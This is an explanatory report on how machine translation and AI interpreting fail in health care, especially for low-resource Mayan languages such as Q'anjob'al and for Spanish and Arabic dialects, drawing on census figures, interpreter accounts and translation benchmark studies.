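# Machine translation failures in medical settings: dialects, low-resource languages and automated interpreting

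## Patients, interpreters and translation machines

Hospitals and clinics increasingly use software to communicate with patients who do not share a language with the staff. Machine translation converts text, such as discharge instructions, appointment letters and patient portal messages, from one language to another. AI interpreters convert speech in one language into speech in another. Both work well in some languages and badly in others, and patients are unlikely to notice errors because those who need these tools generally cannot compare the output with the English original.

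The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, in *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026), counts 27.6 million people in the United States with limited English, about 8.7 percent of the population over the age of five. The health policy organisation KFF, in *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* (2025), gets 27.3 million from the same 2023 survey. Both totals come from a Census Bureau question about how well people who speak another language at home speak English. Every answer below "very well" counts as limited. One member of a household may answer for another, and the question leaves out reading, so the totals are only a rough guide to who could follow a medicine label. Spanish speakers make up 17.6 million of the Commission's figure. The next largest groups speak Chinese, Vietnamese, Korean, Tagalog, Arabic and Russian, followed by many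 smaller groups, as people in the country speak more than 300 languages.

Poor communication affects the care these patients get. Alisa Khan and colleagues (2020), cited by the Commission, found that hospitalised children whose parents had limited English were twice as likely to be harmed by their medical care as children whose parents spoke English well. In a KFF survey, 48 percent of adults with limited English had faced at least one language barrier in health care in the past three years, and 27 percent had had trouble filling a prescription or understanding how to use it. The Commission accepts that income explains part of such gaps. A study of Latino patients with type 2 diabetes by Alicia Fernandez and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of language. Patients with limited English controlled the disease less well than patients with good English, but the difference disappeared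 among those whose doctor spoke their language.

### Text can wait, speech cannot

In health care, the word "translation" is best kept for writing, though people often use it for speech too. Interpreting conveys speech or sign live between people, in the room, by phone or by video. The difference matters for safety. Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, a brief for the California Health Care Foundation, points out that staff can prepare and correct a translation in advance, whereas interpreting leaves no time for anyone to review it. A hospital can therefore have a qualified translator check and correct machine output before the patient gets it. In a live conversation, the only checks are those the speakers make themselves, such as asking a question, noticing a puzzled look or asking for the instructions to be repeated back.

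The health plans, providers and vendors Haynes interviewed in 2025 put phone interpreting at roughly $2 to $5 a minute, on-site interpreting at $45 to $150 or more an hour, and document translation at 10 to 30 cents a word. At those rates, interpreting a 20-minute phone consultation costs $40 to $100 and translating a 500-word discharge sheet costs $50 to $150, which partly explains the appeal of software.

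Patients and staff do not always distinguish between translation and interpreting. Zahra Rahimi, who came to the United States from Afghanistan as a teenager, told the Commission that she used Google Translate to explain her parents' symptoms to a doctor. Using text software to interpret removes the one safeguard that written translation allows, a check by a qualified person before anyone acts on the words.

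### What a qualified interpreter does

A qualified interpreter has shown ability in both languages, knows the medical vocabulary and follows professional ethics. An interpreter's first duty is to convey everything each person says and add nothing. José González interprets Q'anjob'al, a Mayan language of Guatemala, by phone from Florida. In 2018 he told the radio programme The World that children in government shelters, separated from their parents at the border, would ask him what they should say. He had to tell them that he could only repeat exactly what they said, not advise them.

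Interpreters sometimes have to depart from the literal words to convey the exact meaning. Q'anjob'al has no word for "confidentiality", so Carmelina Cadena, who directs an agency called Maya Interpreters, teaches her staff to tell the listener instead that everything said will stay within the walls of the room. If an interpreter skips this, she says, people may hold back and answer that nothing happened. Odilia Romero, who interprets Zapotec, an Indigenous language of Mexico, gave a similar example in Democracy Now!'s *A Translation Crisis at the Border* (2020). A man whose children the authorities had taken told her that his tears fell like the August rain in his region. She had to convey this to English speakers as grief, because the literal words would have baffled them.

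Much of an interpreter's skill lies in knowing when to interrupt. An interpreter who does not recognise a drug name, or cannot tell which of two meanings a patient intends, stops to ask and tells both sides that the question is the interpreter's own. Romero wants interpreters to do the same in relay interpreting, where a message passes through a middle language, such as from English to Spanish to Q'anjob'al. Relay is common for Indigenous languages because few people interpret them directly into English, as González does. It doubles the chances of losing something, and neither doctor nor patient can tell where the loss occurred. The Spanish-English interpreter may be the only person who notices that a colleague has begun borrowing Spanish words or producing incoherent sentences. Romero says that interpreter should stop and offer to explain the term.

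Being bilingual is not enough, and the relatives whom clinics use as interpreters often lack the vocabulary too. Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles told the Commission that patients may also censor themselves to spare a family member. For rare languages, even a credential can mean little. Romero was sure she had failed a test for a company that supplies interpreters to the immigration courts, but she was told her result was excellent. Oswaldo Vidal Martín, who interprets Mam, another Mayan language, added extra text to his test to see whether anyone was checking, and he passed. These are two people's accounts of immigration contractors, not of hospital interpreters, but a hospital buying interpreting in the same languages also needs someone who knows the language to judge the test.

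### Three kinds of machine

A dedicated translation model does one job. Its developers train a neural network on very large numbers of sentence pairs, each a sentence with its translation. Given a new sentence, the network first turns it into lists of numbers that represent every word in its context. It then writes the translation piece by piece, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the original sentence and whatever it has already written. For a source sentence x, a candidate translation made of pieces y₁ to yₙ gets the score

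p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

and the system looks for a candidate that scores high. A high score means that the sentence resembles what the training pairs would lead one to expect. Nothing in the formula checks the dose. Older systems, from the early 2000s, stitched sentences together from separately translated fragments, and the Commission credits the move to whole sentences with better accuracy. Google Translate and Microsoft Translator both made that move.

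A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous general collection of writing, and can then translate, among many other tasks. The user asks in ordinary words and can add conditions, such as a sixth-grade reading level, Mexican usage or the hospital's own list of preferred terms. The same flexibility allows the model to shorten the text, smooth it over or add details. Either kind of model can hallucinate, producing content with no basis in the original. Commercial products often combine the two. LanguageLine, one of the largest interpreting companies, uses both for written text, according to Haynes. A brand name is therefore a poor guide to the model underneath, which the company may replace without changing the name. A test result applies only to the version tested on that date.

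Most AI interpreters are chains of three programs. A speech recogniser transcribes the speech, a translation model of either kind translates the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the result aloud. Errors in one step carry into the next. If a doctor says "fifteen" and the recogniser writes "fifty", the translation model will render "fifty" correctly and the synthetic voice will pronounce it clearly, so nothing will sound wrong to anyone. Hesitation, tone and tears are lost at the first step, since a transcript does not normally include them. The transcript does provide a record, however. Lexi, a Boston start-up in Haynes's survey of vendors, transcribes every conversation, and a team that includes clinicians and certified interpreters audits its work.

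Newer direct speech-to-speech models replace the three-step chain with a single network that takes in audio in one language and generates audio in another. This can shorten the delay and preserve some of the speaker's tone. One drawback is that there may be no intermediate text to inspect, unless the developer has the model produce text alongside the audio. These models also learn from recorded speech, and for most languages translated recordings are scarcer than translated text. Vendors also use "speech-to-speech" for the three-step chain, so a hospital can't tell from the term alone which design it is buying.

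A chain works in a language only if all three of its parts do, so chains support fewer spoken languages than written ones. Jaide Health, another start-up that Haynes describes, supports about 30 spoken and 100 written languages. LanguageLine advertises human interpreters in more than 240 languages, but Haynes warns that vendors usually count a language if they have any interpreter for it, however long the wait.

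### Language, dialect and low-resource language

A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language, with its own words, grammar or pronunciation. Speakers of different dialects can normally understand one another, as a Mexican and an Argentine can in Spanish. When they cannot, linguists generally call the varieties separate languages, though politics and habit often decide which term is used. Mandarin and Cantonese are a familiar hard case. Their speakers share a written language but do not understand each other's speech, the Commission notes, so two patients may be able to read the same leaflet but need different interpreters. Mixteco, from southern Mexico, has more than 50 variants, and speakers of one often cannot understand another, so a nurse who has recorded only "Mixteco" on a chart does not yet know which interpreter to call.

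A low-resource language has little digital text or recorded speech from which a model can learn, however many people speak it. A shortage of interpreters is a separate problem. Silvina de la Iglesia, who runs language services at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, told the Commission that she struggles to find interpreters for Quechua and Fulani and, on certain dates, even for Hebrew. Software can plausibly cover for an absent Hebrew interpreter because Hebrew has plenty of digital text. Machine translation is weakest in languages like Quechua, which has millions of speakers but far less text, and these are the languages for which the hospital most wants it.

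### Q'anjob'al and its relatives

Q'anjob'al, also spelled Kanjobal, is spoken in the mountains of Huehuetenango, in north-western Guatemala, and by a smaller number of people across the border in Chiapas, Mexico. According to *Nuestras voces por nuestros derechos* (2024), a United Nations Population Fund statistical study of Guatemala's Indigenous peoples, 166,261 people aged four or over reported it as their first language in the 2018 census, up from about 135,000 in 2002. Nearly 84 percent of these speakers live in rural areas. The language is not dying out, since nine in ten members of the Q'anjob'al community learned it first.

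Q'anjob'al is a Mayan language, not a dialect of Spanish. Spanish descends from Latin, and Q'anjob'al from Proto-Mayan, the ancestor of about thirty languages that people in Mexico and Central America spoke long before the Spanish arrived. It has consonants that Spanish lacks, including the first sound of its name, a "k" made far back in the mouth with a small burst of air from a closed throat. *Cuaderno de estudio N. 2 Guatemala* (2026), published by FILAC, an intergovernmental fund for Indigenous peoples, describes how for centuries government, society and the speakers themselves treated Spanish as the official language and the Mayan languages as "dialects" for use at home. A patient may therefore call her own language a *dialecto*, and a clerk who hears that word may well write down "Spanish".

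Nor does one Mayan interpreter serve for all. Guatemala recognises 22 Mayan languages, which Rachel Nolan, who reported on the interpreters for *The New Yorker*, calls mutually unintelligible. Q'anjob'al belongs to the western side of the family, and its closest relatives are Akateko and Popti'. Mam and K'iche', which have many more speakers, both belong to the eastern side. The kinship is roughly like that of English and German, with a common ancestor and recognisable patterns but no conversation. UNFPA's census figures for the three are these:

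| Language | Side of the Mayan family | First-language speakers aged 4+ (2018) | Living in rural areas | Share of its own community who learned it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q'anjob'al | Western | 166,261 | 84% | 90% |
| Mam | Eastern | 590,641 | 80% | 78% |
| K'iche' | Eastern | 1,054,818 | 62% | 68% |

The United States has no comparable figure, because the Census Bureau's annual survey sorts languages into 42 groups and Q'anjob'al is not one of them. Speakers have been arriving since at least the 1980s, when Cadena and her mother came. González arrived in the 1990s and spent about 12 years explaining local rules to new immigrants in Jupiter, Florida, before he became an interpreter. Migration from Guatemala later grew sharply. Democracy Now! reported that the United States detained about 250,000 Guatemalans at its southern border in a single year around 2019, and that at least half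 were Mayan.

### Three patients behind one word

Patients listed as "Spanish-speaking" on their charts can have very different language backgrounds. One may read and speak a Spanish close to that of newspapers and textbooks, which translation software handles best. Another may be a native speaker of a regional variety with different everyday words. For example, *guagua* means "bus" in Cuba and "baby" in Chile. A third may speak Q'anjob'al or Mam as a first language and know a little Spanish from the market.

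That third patient is easy to miss. In Guatemala, 38.6 percent of people aged seven or over with a Mayan mother tongue speak no other language, and women make up 59 percent of that group. Most of the rest report speaking Spanish too, but the census does not show how much they know. Cadena says that she and her mother arrived with enough Spanish to get a job, shop and cash a cheque, but her mother then had to go through official interviews in Spanish. She says people in that position do not say when they have not understood, because they do not want to anger anyone. Nolan adds that Mayan speakers who were treated with contempt at home for their poor Spanish may claim to speak it abroad. In California, where people from Indigenous communities in Mexico make up a third of the farm workforce, the Commission says that officials often wrongly assume these workers speak Spanish.

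The case of Mario Perez Domingo, a Mam speaker, shows how serious the mistake can be. Nolan describes his Spanish as good enough to go to the store or perhaps sell tomatoes. At the US border in 2018, an agent asked him in Spanish whether he had paid for his two-year-old daughter's birth certificate. He said yes because Guatemalan registries charge a small fee, and because he was frightened and saying yes to most things. The agent took this as proof of forgery, and officials kept father and daughter apart for months, until Vidal Martín interpreted for him and a lawyer could learn the facts. A nurse who asks such a patient "¿Entiende?" (do you understand?) will probably also hear yes. Asking him to explain in his own words how he will take the medicine is a better test and takes less than a minute.

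## Why languages with little written data are translated worse

Translation software is least reliable for languages with little written data, such as Q'anjob'al. Translation models learn from examples, and for most of the world's 7,000 languages these are few, come largely from religious texts and have inconsistent spelling. Models trained on them make errors that hospital staff are unlikely to notice.

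### Few sentence pairs, and most of them scripture

Some languages have far fewer translated sentence pairs available for training than others. Katy Felkner, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, had 13 million pairs for a Spanish–English model but only about 15,000 for English and K'iche'. She told Dawson (2022), in *Lost in Translation at the Border*, that a word or construction has to appear many times in the training data before a model can learn where it belongs and how to translate it. In 15,000 sentences, most words appear only a few times, and the name of a blood thinner probably doesn't appear at all.

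*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested a model on 1,560 languages and found that translation quality rose with the number of sentence pairs available. The clearest changes came at about 40,000 pairs and about one million. A language has roughly 40,000 pairs once somebody has translated the Bible and one other source into it. On a separate test set, translating out of English, the model scored 60.7 for languages with more than 50 million pairs, 45.8 for those with one to 50 million, 30.8 for those with 40,000 to a million, and 18.8 for those with 1,000 to 40,000.

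Those are ChrF++ scores, which run from 0 to 100. ChrF takes every run of one to six characters in the machine's output and looks for it in a human translation of the same sentence. Call P the share of the output's runs that occur in the human version, and R the share of the human version's runs that occur in the output. The score, times 100, is then

ChrF = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

The formula weights R more heavily, so omissions lower the score more than additions do. ChrF++ also counts single words and word pairs. A word with a wrong ending still adds something to the score, which makes ChrF++ fairer than the older BLEU to languages with many word endings. BLEU uses the same scale but counts only runs of one to four whole words. Google's documentation gives a rule of thumb that a BLEU score under 10 means "almost useless" and 30 to 40 means understandable to good.

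Much of the available text in these languages is religious. The Bible is available in more than 2,000 languages, many versions are free to use, and the numbered verses make it easy to match passages between languages. Alastruey and colleagues used about 600 million sentences of Bible text for training. They warn that its language is often old and formal, and that a model that writes in this style will sound unnatural and make mistakes.

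*Curated Datasets and Neural Models for Machine Translation of Informal Registers* (Lou, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to translate Mam, a Mayan language, into Spanish. The training data was about 131,850 sentence pairs from the New Testament and jw.org, the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. The model scored a BLEU of 0.9 on everyday Mam. Adding 1,093 everyday sentences, less than one percent more data, raised the score to 3.8, partly because the added sentences came from the same source as the test sentences. Both scores are far too low for practical use, but the experiment suggests that more religious text would not have helped much.

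Traces of religious style appear in the output of commercial systems. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on COVID-19 texts. When GPT-5.4-mini translated Lingala, a central African language, into English, it rendered "doctors" as "healers" and "as of March 19" as "on the 19th day of the third month". Religious training text is the likely cause, though the study did not confirm this.

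### Unsettled spelling

Mayan languages have had an official spelling for only a few decades. Schools in Guatemala long discouraged or punished their use before the country founded its Academy of Mayan Languages in 1990. Many speakers still find their own language harder to read than Spanish, so even a correct Q'anjob'al leaflet may be of little use to a patient who never learned to read the language.

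A model treats each spelling as a different word until it learns otherwise from the data. If a word occurs ten times in two spellings, the model may have six examples of one word and four of another. The Q'anjob'al menu on mayanlanguages.wiki's *About Q'anjob'al* page spells what looks like a single word for "language" as both *qanub'al* and *q'anub'al*. The page also writes the name of the language with three different apostrophe characters. They look nearly identical on screen, but a computer stores them as separate symbols, so the name becomes three different words unless someone first converts them to a single character. Software designed for English also often treats the apostrophe as punctuation, although in Mayan spelling it is part of a consonant.

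Errors in the source documents make the problem worse. The Academy's Mam vocabulary came as a PDF that used "õ" throughout for the "sh" sound, which is correctly spelled "xh". Lou and colleagues noticed the error only after comparing the file with other Mam texts.

### Long words cut in the wrong place

Many Mayan words hold several meaningful parts. This sentence comes from the Academy's vocabulary of Q'eqchi', a language with more than half a million speakers:

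*Sa' li qaatinob'aal yo xch'ikb'al rib' naab'al ab'lil aatin.*

Lou and colleagues translate it as "There are many loanwords being introduced into our language." The third word, *qaatinob'aal*, means "our language". It combines *q-* ("our"), *aatin* ("word" or "speech") and *-ob'aal*, an ending that marks the means of doing something. *Aatin* also appears at the end of the sentence, in the phrase for "loanwords". "His language" or "her language" is *raatinob'aal*, with only the first letter changed. An English model gets the same word, "language", in all these phrases, while a Q'eqchi' model gets different strings.

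Translation models first cut text into pieces, usually by byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single characters, joins the two neighbours that occur together most often in the training text into one piece, and repeats. Lou and colleagues did this 60,000 times on Spanish and all their Mayan data combined. Common sequences become single pieces, and which sequences are common depends mostly on the languages with the most text. A model with little Q'eqchi' data could therefore cut *qaatinob'aal* ("our language") into something like *qa + at + ino + b' + aal*. None of these pieces is *aatin* ("word"), so the model cannot easily connect *qaatinob'aal* with *aatin* or *raatinob'aal*.

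Translation software splits long words into fragments and can handle them if it has enough text to learn what the fragments mean together. Turkish has very long words, but a model has millions of Turkish sentences to learn from. With only a few thousand sentences, a model does not learn this, and in a medical text the fragment it misreads may be the one that shows whose tablets they are. To reduce the problem, Alastruey and colleagues enlarged their model's vocabulary to about 256,000 fragments.

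### Missing medical terms

A language may have no established word for a diagnosis, or the word may be missing from the training data. A human interpreter can stop and explain, as Cadena's interpreters do with "confidentiality" in Q'anjob'al. A model has to output something, often the nearest word it has. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite translated a phrase about a patient's history of diabetes from Dinka, a language of South Sudan, as "What is the name you have been given in the sugar?" The Dinka phrase probably describes diabetes in terms of sugar, as many languages do. A condition in which bone tissue dies became the "bone of death".

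The same model, translating Nigerian Fulfulde, repeatedly wrote "frog" where the original had "fever". An English-speaking doctor would at least notice that something was wrong, but if the model made such an error translating from English into Fulfulde, only the patient would see it.

### Help from related languages, and its limits

A model can make up for some missing data by learning several languages at once, because patterns from one carry over to another. Lou and colleagues trained one model on Q'anjob'al alone and another on all their Mayan data. The BLEU score rose from 3.5 to 5.8 for Q'anjob'al into Spanish and from 4.0 to 7.1 for Spanish into Q'anjob'al. The combined model did better in every case except Ixil into Spanish, where the score fell from 8.4 to 5.8.

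The benefit is largest when a language has a close relative with plenty of text. Alastruey and colleagues' model translated some languages well from under 1,000 sentence pairs, apparently for this reason. Q'anjob'al and the other Mayan languages have no such relative. Felkner got some benefit from starting with an English–Spanish model. Lou and colleagues tried something similar with NLLB-200, a Meta model for 200 languages, none of them Mayan. It usually beat their other single-language models, but they doubt that it gave the Mayan languages much beyond a few dozen Spanish loanwords.

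Models can also confuse related languages. When Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini for Kurmanji Kurdish, both wrote Sorani Kurdish, which uses a different script. A Kurmanji speaker would see the mistake immediately, and a nurse might notice it by comparing the page with an earlier leaflet. Mayan languages all use the Latin alphabet and share many letter combinations, so a nurse would not have this clue if a model wrote K'iche' in place of Q'anjob'al. Training data can also be mislabelled, for instance because some people count Akateko as a dialect of Q'anjob'al and others as a separate language.

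### Fluent sentences from little evidence

As the formula in the previous section shows, a translation model chooses each piece based on the original sentence and the pieces it has already written. If the model learned little about the original language in training, it relies mostly on the pieces already written. The result can be good English that has nothing to do with the original sentence.

In examples collected by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-4o translated the Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." GPT-5.4-mini translated a Dinka sentence about screening patients with fever as a remark that people are lazy, foolish and full of hatred. Gemini translated a Dinka sentence about the World Health Organization advising against coveralls as one about the organisation withholding approval for masks. This last error is the most dangerous of the three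 because nothing in it would make a reader suspicious.

Refusing to translate is safer than translating badly. When asked to translate into Dinka, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned a statement that it could not do so for 45 percent of the sentences, and Gemini returned nothing for 55 percent. GPT-5.4 produced Dinka, but its BLEU score was 3 out of 100.

Fluency is also a reason why systems score higher translating into English than out of it. Microsoft's translator scored 57.5 on ChrF++ from Amharic into English and 35.8 from English into Amharic. Alastruey and colleagues found the same imbalance across many more languages. By an automatic estimate, their best model conveys the core meaning of most sentences when it translates into English from 440 languages, twice as many as NLLB-200. Translating into those languages is harder. The earlier models they tested produced near-random text in all but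 the best 300 to 400 languages. Their own models stayed above that level for about 1,200, but the researchers had no automatic way to tell whether the output was grammatical. Hospitals mostly need translation out of English, because discharge instructions are first written in English.

### What researchers have built for Mayan languages

MayanV is the main public collection of everyday Mayan text with translations. It pairs 15 languages, including Q'anjob'al, with Spanish. Its text consists of example sentences from a Tzeltal dictionary, which supplied more than a third of the total, and from vocabularies of the other 14 languages published by the Academy of Mayan Languages. The Q'anjob'al part has 3,014 sentences and about 18,000 words, roughly 60 printed pages. Lou and colleagues had no other Q'anjob'al text, so after setting aside 2,000 sentences for tuning and testing, they had 1,014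 left for training.

The table gives their best results for models trained from scratch, with the total number of sentence pairs for each language.

| Language | Everyday pairs in MayanV | Pairs from all sources | BLEU into Spanish | BLEU from Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q'anjob'al | 3,014 | 3,014 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Mam | 3,093 | 134,943 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| K'iche' | 2,632 | 94,581 | 7.8 | 10.1 |
| Q'eqchi' | 4,133 | 121,883 | 12.4 | 18.8 |
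| Tzeltal | 19,846 | 140,276 | 70.0 | 64.1 |

Mam has about 45 times as much text as Q'anjob'al but scores about the same in one direction and worse in the other. Tzeltal, from Chiapas in Mexico, has almost 20,000 everyday sentences and scores as high as major languages do elsewhere. Lou and colleagues take this as evidence that everyday text is valuable. They are probably right, but the Tzeltal result calls for caution because all those sentences come from one dictionary. The test sentences may therefore closely resemble the training sentences, and a discharge letter would not. Lou and colleagues also warn that imprecise translations could endanger users' health and safety.

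Later work uses large language models. Rangel and Kobayashi, in *Advancing NMT for Indigenous Languages*, adapted models trained on Spanish to translate Yucatec Maya and Chol, two Mayan languages of Mexico, using 28,135 translation pairs. Their best ChrF++ score was 50, which cannot be compared with the BLEU figures above because it is a different metric computed on different sentences. Vasselli, Martínez Peguero and colleagues (2026) tested five families of large language models on 13 Indigenous languages of the Americas, with tasks such as identifying the language and classifying its grammar. Results varied widely by language and by model, so a good result in Guarani is weak evidence of how well a model handles Q'anjob'al.

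### Tests on health texts in other languages

No comparable test on medical text exists for the four Guatemalan languages in the table, so the nearest evidence comes from other low-resource languages. *OpenWHO* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 26,824 sentence pairs from the World Health Organization's online courses, covering more than 20 languages, nine of them low-resource. Professional translators wrote the translations. The courses were behind a login page, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

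The team tested models on one course, about hand hygiene, always translating from English. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large language model, scored 55.32 on ChrF++, and the 54-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, scored 50.52. The comparison leaves out Tetun, which NLLB-200 does not cover. Most of Gemini's lead came from receiving the whole document at once, while NLLB-200 translated one sentence at a time. When Gemini also translated sentence by sentence, the two scored within 1.5 points of each other. Two other large language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3, scored below NLLB-200 even with the whole document.

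In an automatic error check, Gemini made fewer mistranslations and used fewer wrong terms than NLLB-200, but left out more of the text. That may be acceptable for a leaflet on hand washing, but it may not be for a list of medicines, because a patient cannot tell that a line is missing. No human readers judged the translations. The nine languages tested were Albanian, Armenian, Azerbaijani, Georgian, Kazakh, Macedonian, Sinhala, Somali and Tetun. These are easier cases than Q'anjob'al because each is an official language of a country and is used in schools and newspapers.

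The study by Bansal and colleagues, first posted in January 2026, includes languages with less written data. They asked whether machine translation would be good enough to use in the next pandemic. For their current results, from May and June 2026, they tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, three GPT models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 2,100 sentences about COVID-19 in 36 languages. They called a system usable in a language if it scored at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on ChrF++, and borderline if it passed only one of the two.

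For global and regional languages such as Spanish, Arabic and Swahili, at least one system was usable both to and from English. The results were much worse for the languages that the aid organisation Translators without Borders had marked as priorities, most of them African. Of these, only Khmer and Lingala had a usable system for translation from English, while about half had one for translation into English. Translation into English was easier, but no system reached even the borderline level for Dinka. For Lingala, quality also depended heavily on the product, with Microsoft scoring 44 on BLEU from English and Google 15.

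The thresholds are rules of thumb, so four people checked a sample of the English output against human translations. Their ratings followed the automatic scores closely, though there were only seven sets of output to compare. Microsoft's Lingala-to-English output just passed the thresholds for "usable", yet the raters found critical errors in 7.1 percent of its sentences. Critical errors include misleading mistranslations and errors with health consequences. If they occurred independently at that rate, a ten-sentence message would have about an even chance of containing at least one.

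The two studies' findings on large language models seem to conflict, since Bansal and colleagues found the models weaker than Google's and Microsoft's translation systems in most low-resource languages. Differences in set-up explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues translated one sentence at a time, which removed the advantage that Merx and colleagues had measured, and compared the language models with commercial products instead of NLLB-200. They also used mostly small, cheap models and turned off step-by-step reasoning in GPT-5.4, because it made translation slow and expensive and sometimes left the output blank.

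Large language models have nonetheless improved translation. They can use a whole document, so a term at the top of a page can clarify a word further down. They can also learn much from untranslated text, which is easier to find than sentence pairs. In 2022 Google Translate added 24 languages for which its model had seen no example translations. In June 2024 it added 110 more with the help of PaLM 2, a large language model.

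### What "supported" means

When a company says its product supports a language, it means the product accepts the language and returns text. Bansal and colleagues counted GPT-5.4-mini as supporting all 36 of their languages because it rarely failed to produce output, though it scored under 3 on BLEU when translating into Dinka. Translation quality for a supported language can also change without notice. Microsoft's ChrF++ score for translation into Pashto fell from 46.6 in 2023 to 37.8 in 2025 and had recovered only to 39.5 by 2026.

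Few Mayan languages have commercial machine translation. Yucatec Maya is the only one on Microsoft's *language support* page as of March 2026. Google Translate added Q'eqchi' in its 2024 expansion. Machine Translate's volunteer-edited *Mam* page lists Google Translate and a Chinese service, Niutrans, as supporting Mam. In September 2025 Machine Translate counted four Mayan languages with any commercial translation service. Mam, Q'eqchi' and Yucatec Maya make three, so by that count Q'anjob'al, K'iche' or both had none. A hospital that needs either language should ask the vendor to confirm the exact language in writing, since "Mayan" on a sales sheet could refer to any of the thirty Mayan languages.

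These lists cover only text. For speech, Alastruey and colleagues suggest connecting their translation models to Omnilingual ASR, a speech recogniser from Meta. This is a proposal for researchers, and the combined system would still need a synthetic voice to answer a patient aloud.

None of these companies appears to have published accuracy figures, medical or otherwise, for Q'anjob'al, Mam, K'iche' or Q'eqchi'. Accuracy in one language doesn't establish accuracy in another. Bansal and colleagues mention US emergency managers who judged Google Translate in every language by checking the one a colleague spoke. A hospital makes the same mistake if it checks a tool's Spanish discharge letters and then relies on the tool for Q'eqchi'. General chatbots have no menu of supported languages, so a nurse who asks one for Q'anjob'al may well get a page of text with no sign of uncertainty that nobody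 on the ward can read.

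## Why dialects and accents cause errors

Translation tools also fail in languages they support well. One menu entry, such as "Spanish" or "Arabic", covers many dialects, and a tool tends to write the most common standard form whoever the reader is. Most published text is in the standard language, while patients use regional words, have accents and mix languages. Scarce data is not the main cause, since one web collection alone holds about 250 million Spanish documents.

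### One label, many varieties

Multilingual translation models usually choose the output language from a short tag that the software adds to the source sentence, and most have one tag per language. *Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties* (De la Torre Veguillas, Gerdt and colleagues, 2026) uses MADLAD-400, a Google model for more than 400 languages. The model's single Spanish tag produces a mixture of regional varieties. For example, "Dejé mi teléfono celular en el coche" ("I left my cell phone in the car") combines the Latin American word for a mobile phone with Spain's word for a car. Alastruey and colleagues' examples of faulty translation include a sentence with Mexican slang (*chido*) and an Argentine verb form (*acordate*).

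The mixture comes from the training text. Web pages rarely state where their authors live, so de la Torre Veguillas and colleagues built a classifier to sort the 250 million documents into Spain and Latin America, using the country codes in web addresses as a guide. The classifier was reliable on whole documents but close to random on single sentences. A patient's two-line message may likewise contain no clue to the dialect.

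The team then trained a version with a separate tag for the Spanish of Spain. In a test of everyday words that differ between regions, such as those for phone and juice, it chose Spain's word 97 percent of the time, up from 62 percent. Yet its ChrF++ score on FLORES-200, a standard test set, fell slightly, from 54.1 to 53.4. FLORES sentences are formal, and only about one in a hundred of the Spanish reference translations contains a word typical of either region, so choosing the right word can barely affect the score. The general Spanish tag's output also changed, and it matched the new tag's for 87 percent of sentences, so a developer who tunes a tool for one country may change it for all the others.

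Large language models also do best on the Spanish of Spain. In *It's the same but not the same*, Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025) asked nine models 30 multiple-choice questions on grammar and vocabulary, telling them to answer as a native of a given region. GPT-4o, the best of the nine, answered 29 correctly for Spain and 21 for Mexico and Central America, although Mexican Spanish has the most speakers.

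Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, ran a larger test on ten models, using a database in which local linguists had marked the usual words for 934 things. In one part, the model had to pick from a list every word that people in a given country normally use. If A is the linguists' set and B the model's, the raw score J is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. A model can score by luck, so Kawasaki corrects for E, the score that random picking would give:

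adjusted score = (J − E) / (1 − E)

The list for "car" has six words, of which Argentines normally use three, *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*. If a model answers *auto* and *carro*, its answer and the linguists' answer contain four different words between them and share one, so J is 0.25. Random picking would also give about 0.25, so the adjusted score is 0, while a perfect answer would score 1.

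GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.346. Averaged over the ten models, Spain had the highest score of the 21 countries, at 0.380. Chile scored lowest with every model, at 0.125 to 0.152. Most of the models were small or older, and the test measures a model's answers about usage, not its word choices in translation. Still, a model that cannot distinguish Chilean words from others is unlikely to use them when translating for a Chilean patient.

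Arabic has a wider gap between writing and speech. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is used in formal writing and broadcasting, but native speakers grow up with dialects, some of which are mutually unintelligible. Because most Arabic text is in MSA, models drift towards it. A speech recogniser described in *Sada-ASR* (2026) writes the Lebanese words for "a lot" and "more" with their standard consonants, which Lebanese speakers do not pronounce. For *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), researchers asked a language model to turn medical conversations from MSA into four dialects. They told it not to produce "MSA with a few dialect particles sprinkled in" and to check whether a real patient would say each sentence. However, in *Almieyar*, a test of 12 recognisers on 17 Arabic dialects, Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues (2026) found that the systems did replace dialect forms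 with standard ones, but that this was not the main type of error.

### Words that mean something else elsewhere

When a sentence gives no sign of the speaker's dialect, a translation model in effect averages over all of them. For a sentence x and a translation y,

p(y | x) = p(dialect A | x) × p(y | x, dialect A) + p(dialect B | x) × p(y | x, dialect B) + …

If nine in ten training sentences with *guagua* were Cuban and meant a bus, the model would give that meaning a weight of about 0.9. When a Chilean mother typed "La guagua está caliente" (the baby feels hot), it would probably write that the bus is hot. If she added that she had already called the paediatrician, the weights would shift and the translation might well be right. Short messages are therefore riskier, because they give the model less context.

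A better-known example is *intoxicado*, which an English speaker will take for "intoxicated". It means that someone has food poisoning, according to KFF Health News' *¿Cómo Se Dice?*, a report on California's plan to translate health documents with AI. In NPR's *In the hospital, a bad translation can destroy a life* (2014), Helen Eby, a certified medical interpreter in Oregon, defines it more broadly as being ill from something one has taken in, such as food or a drug.

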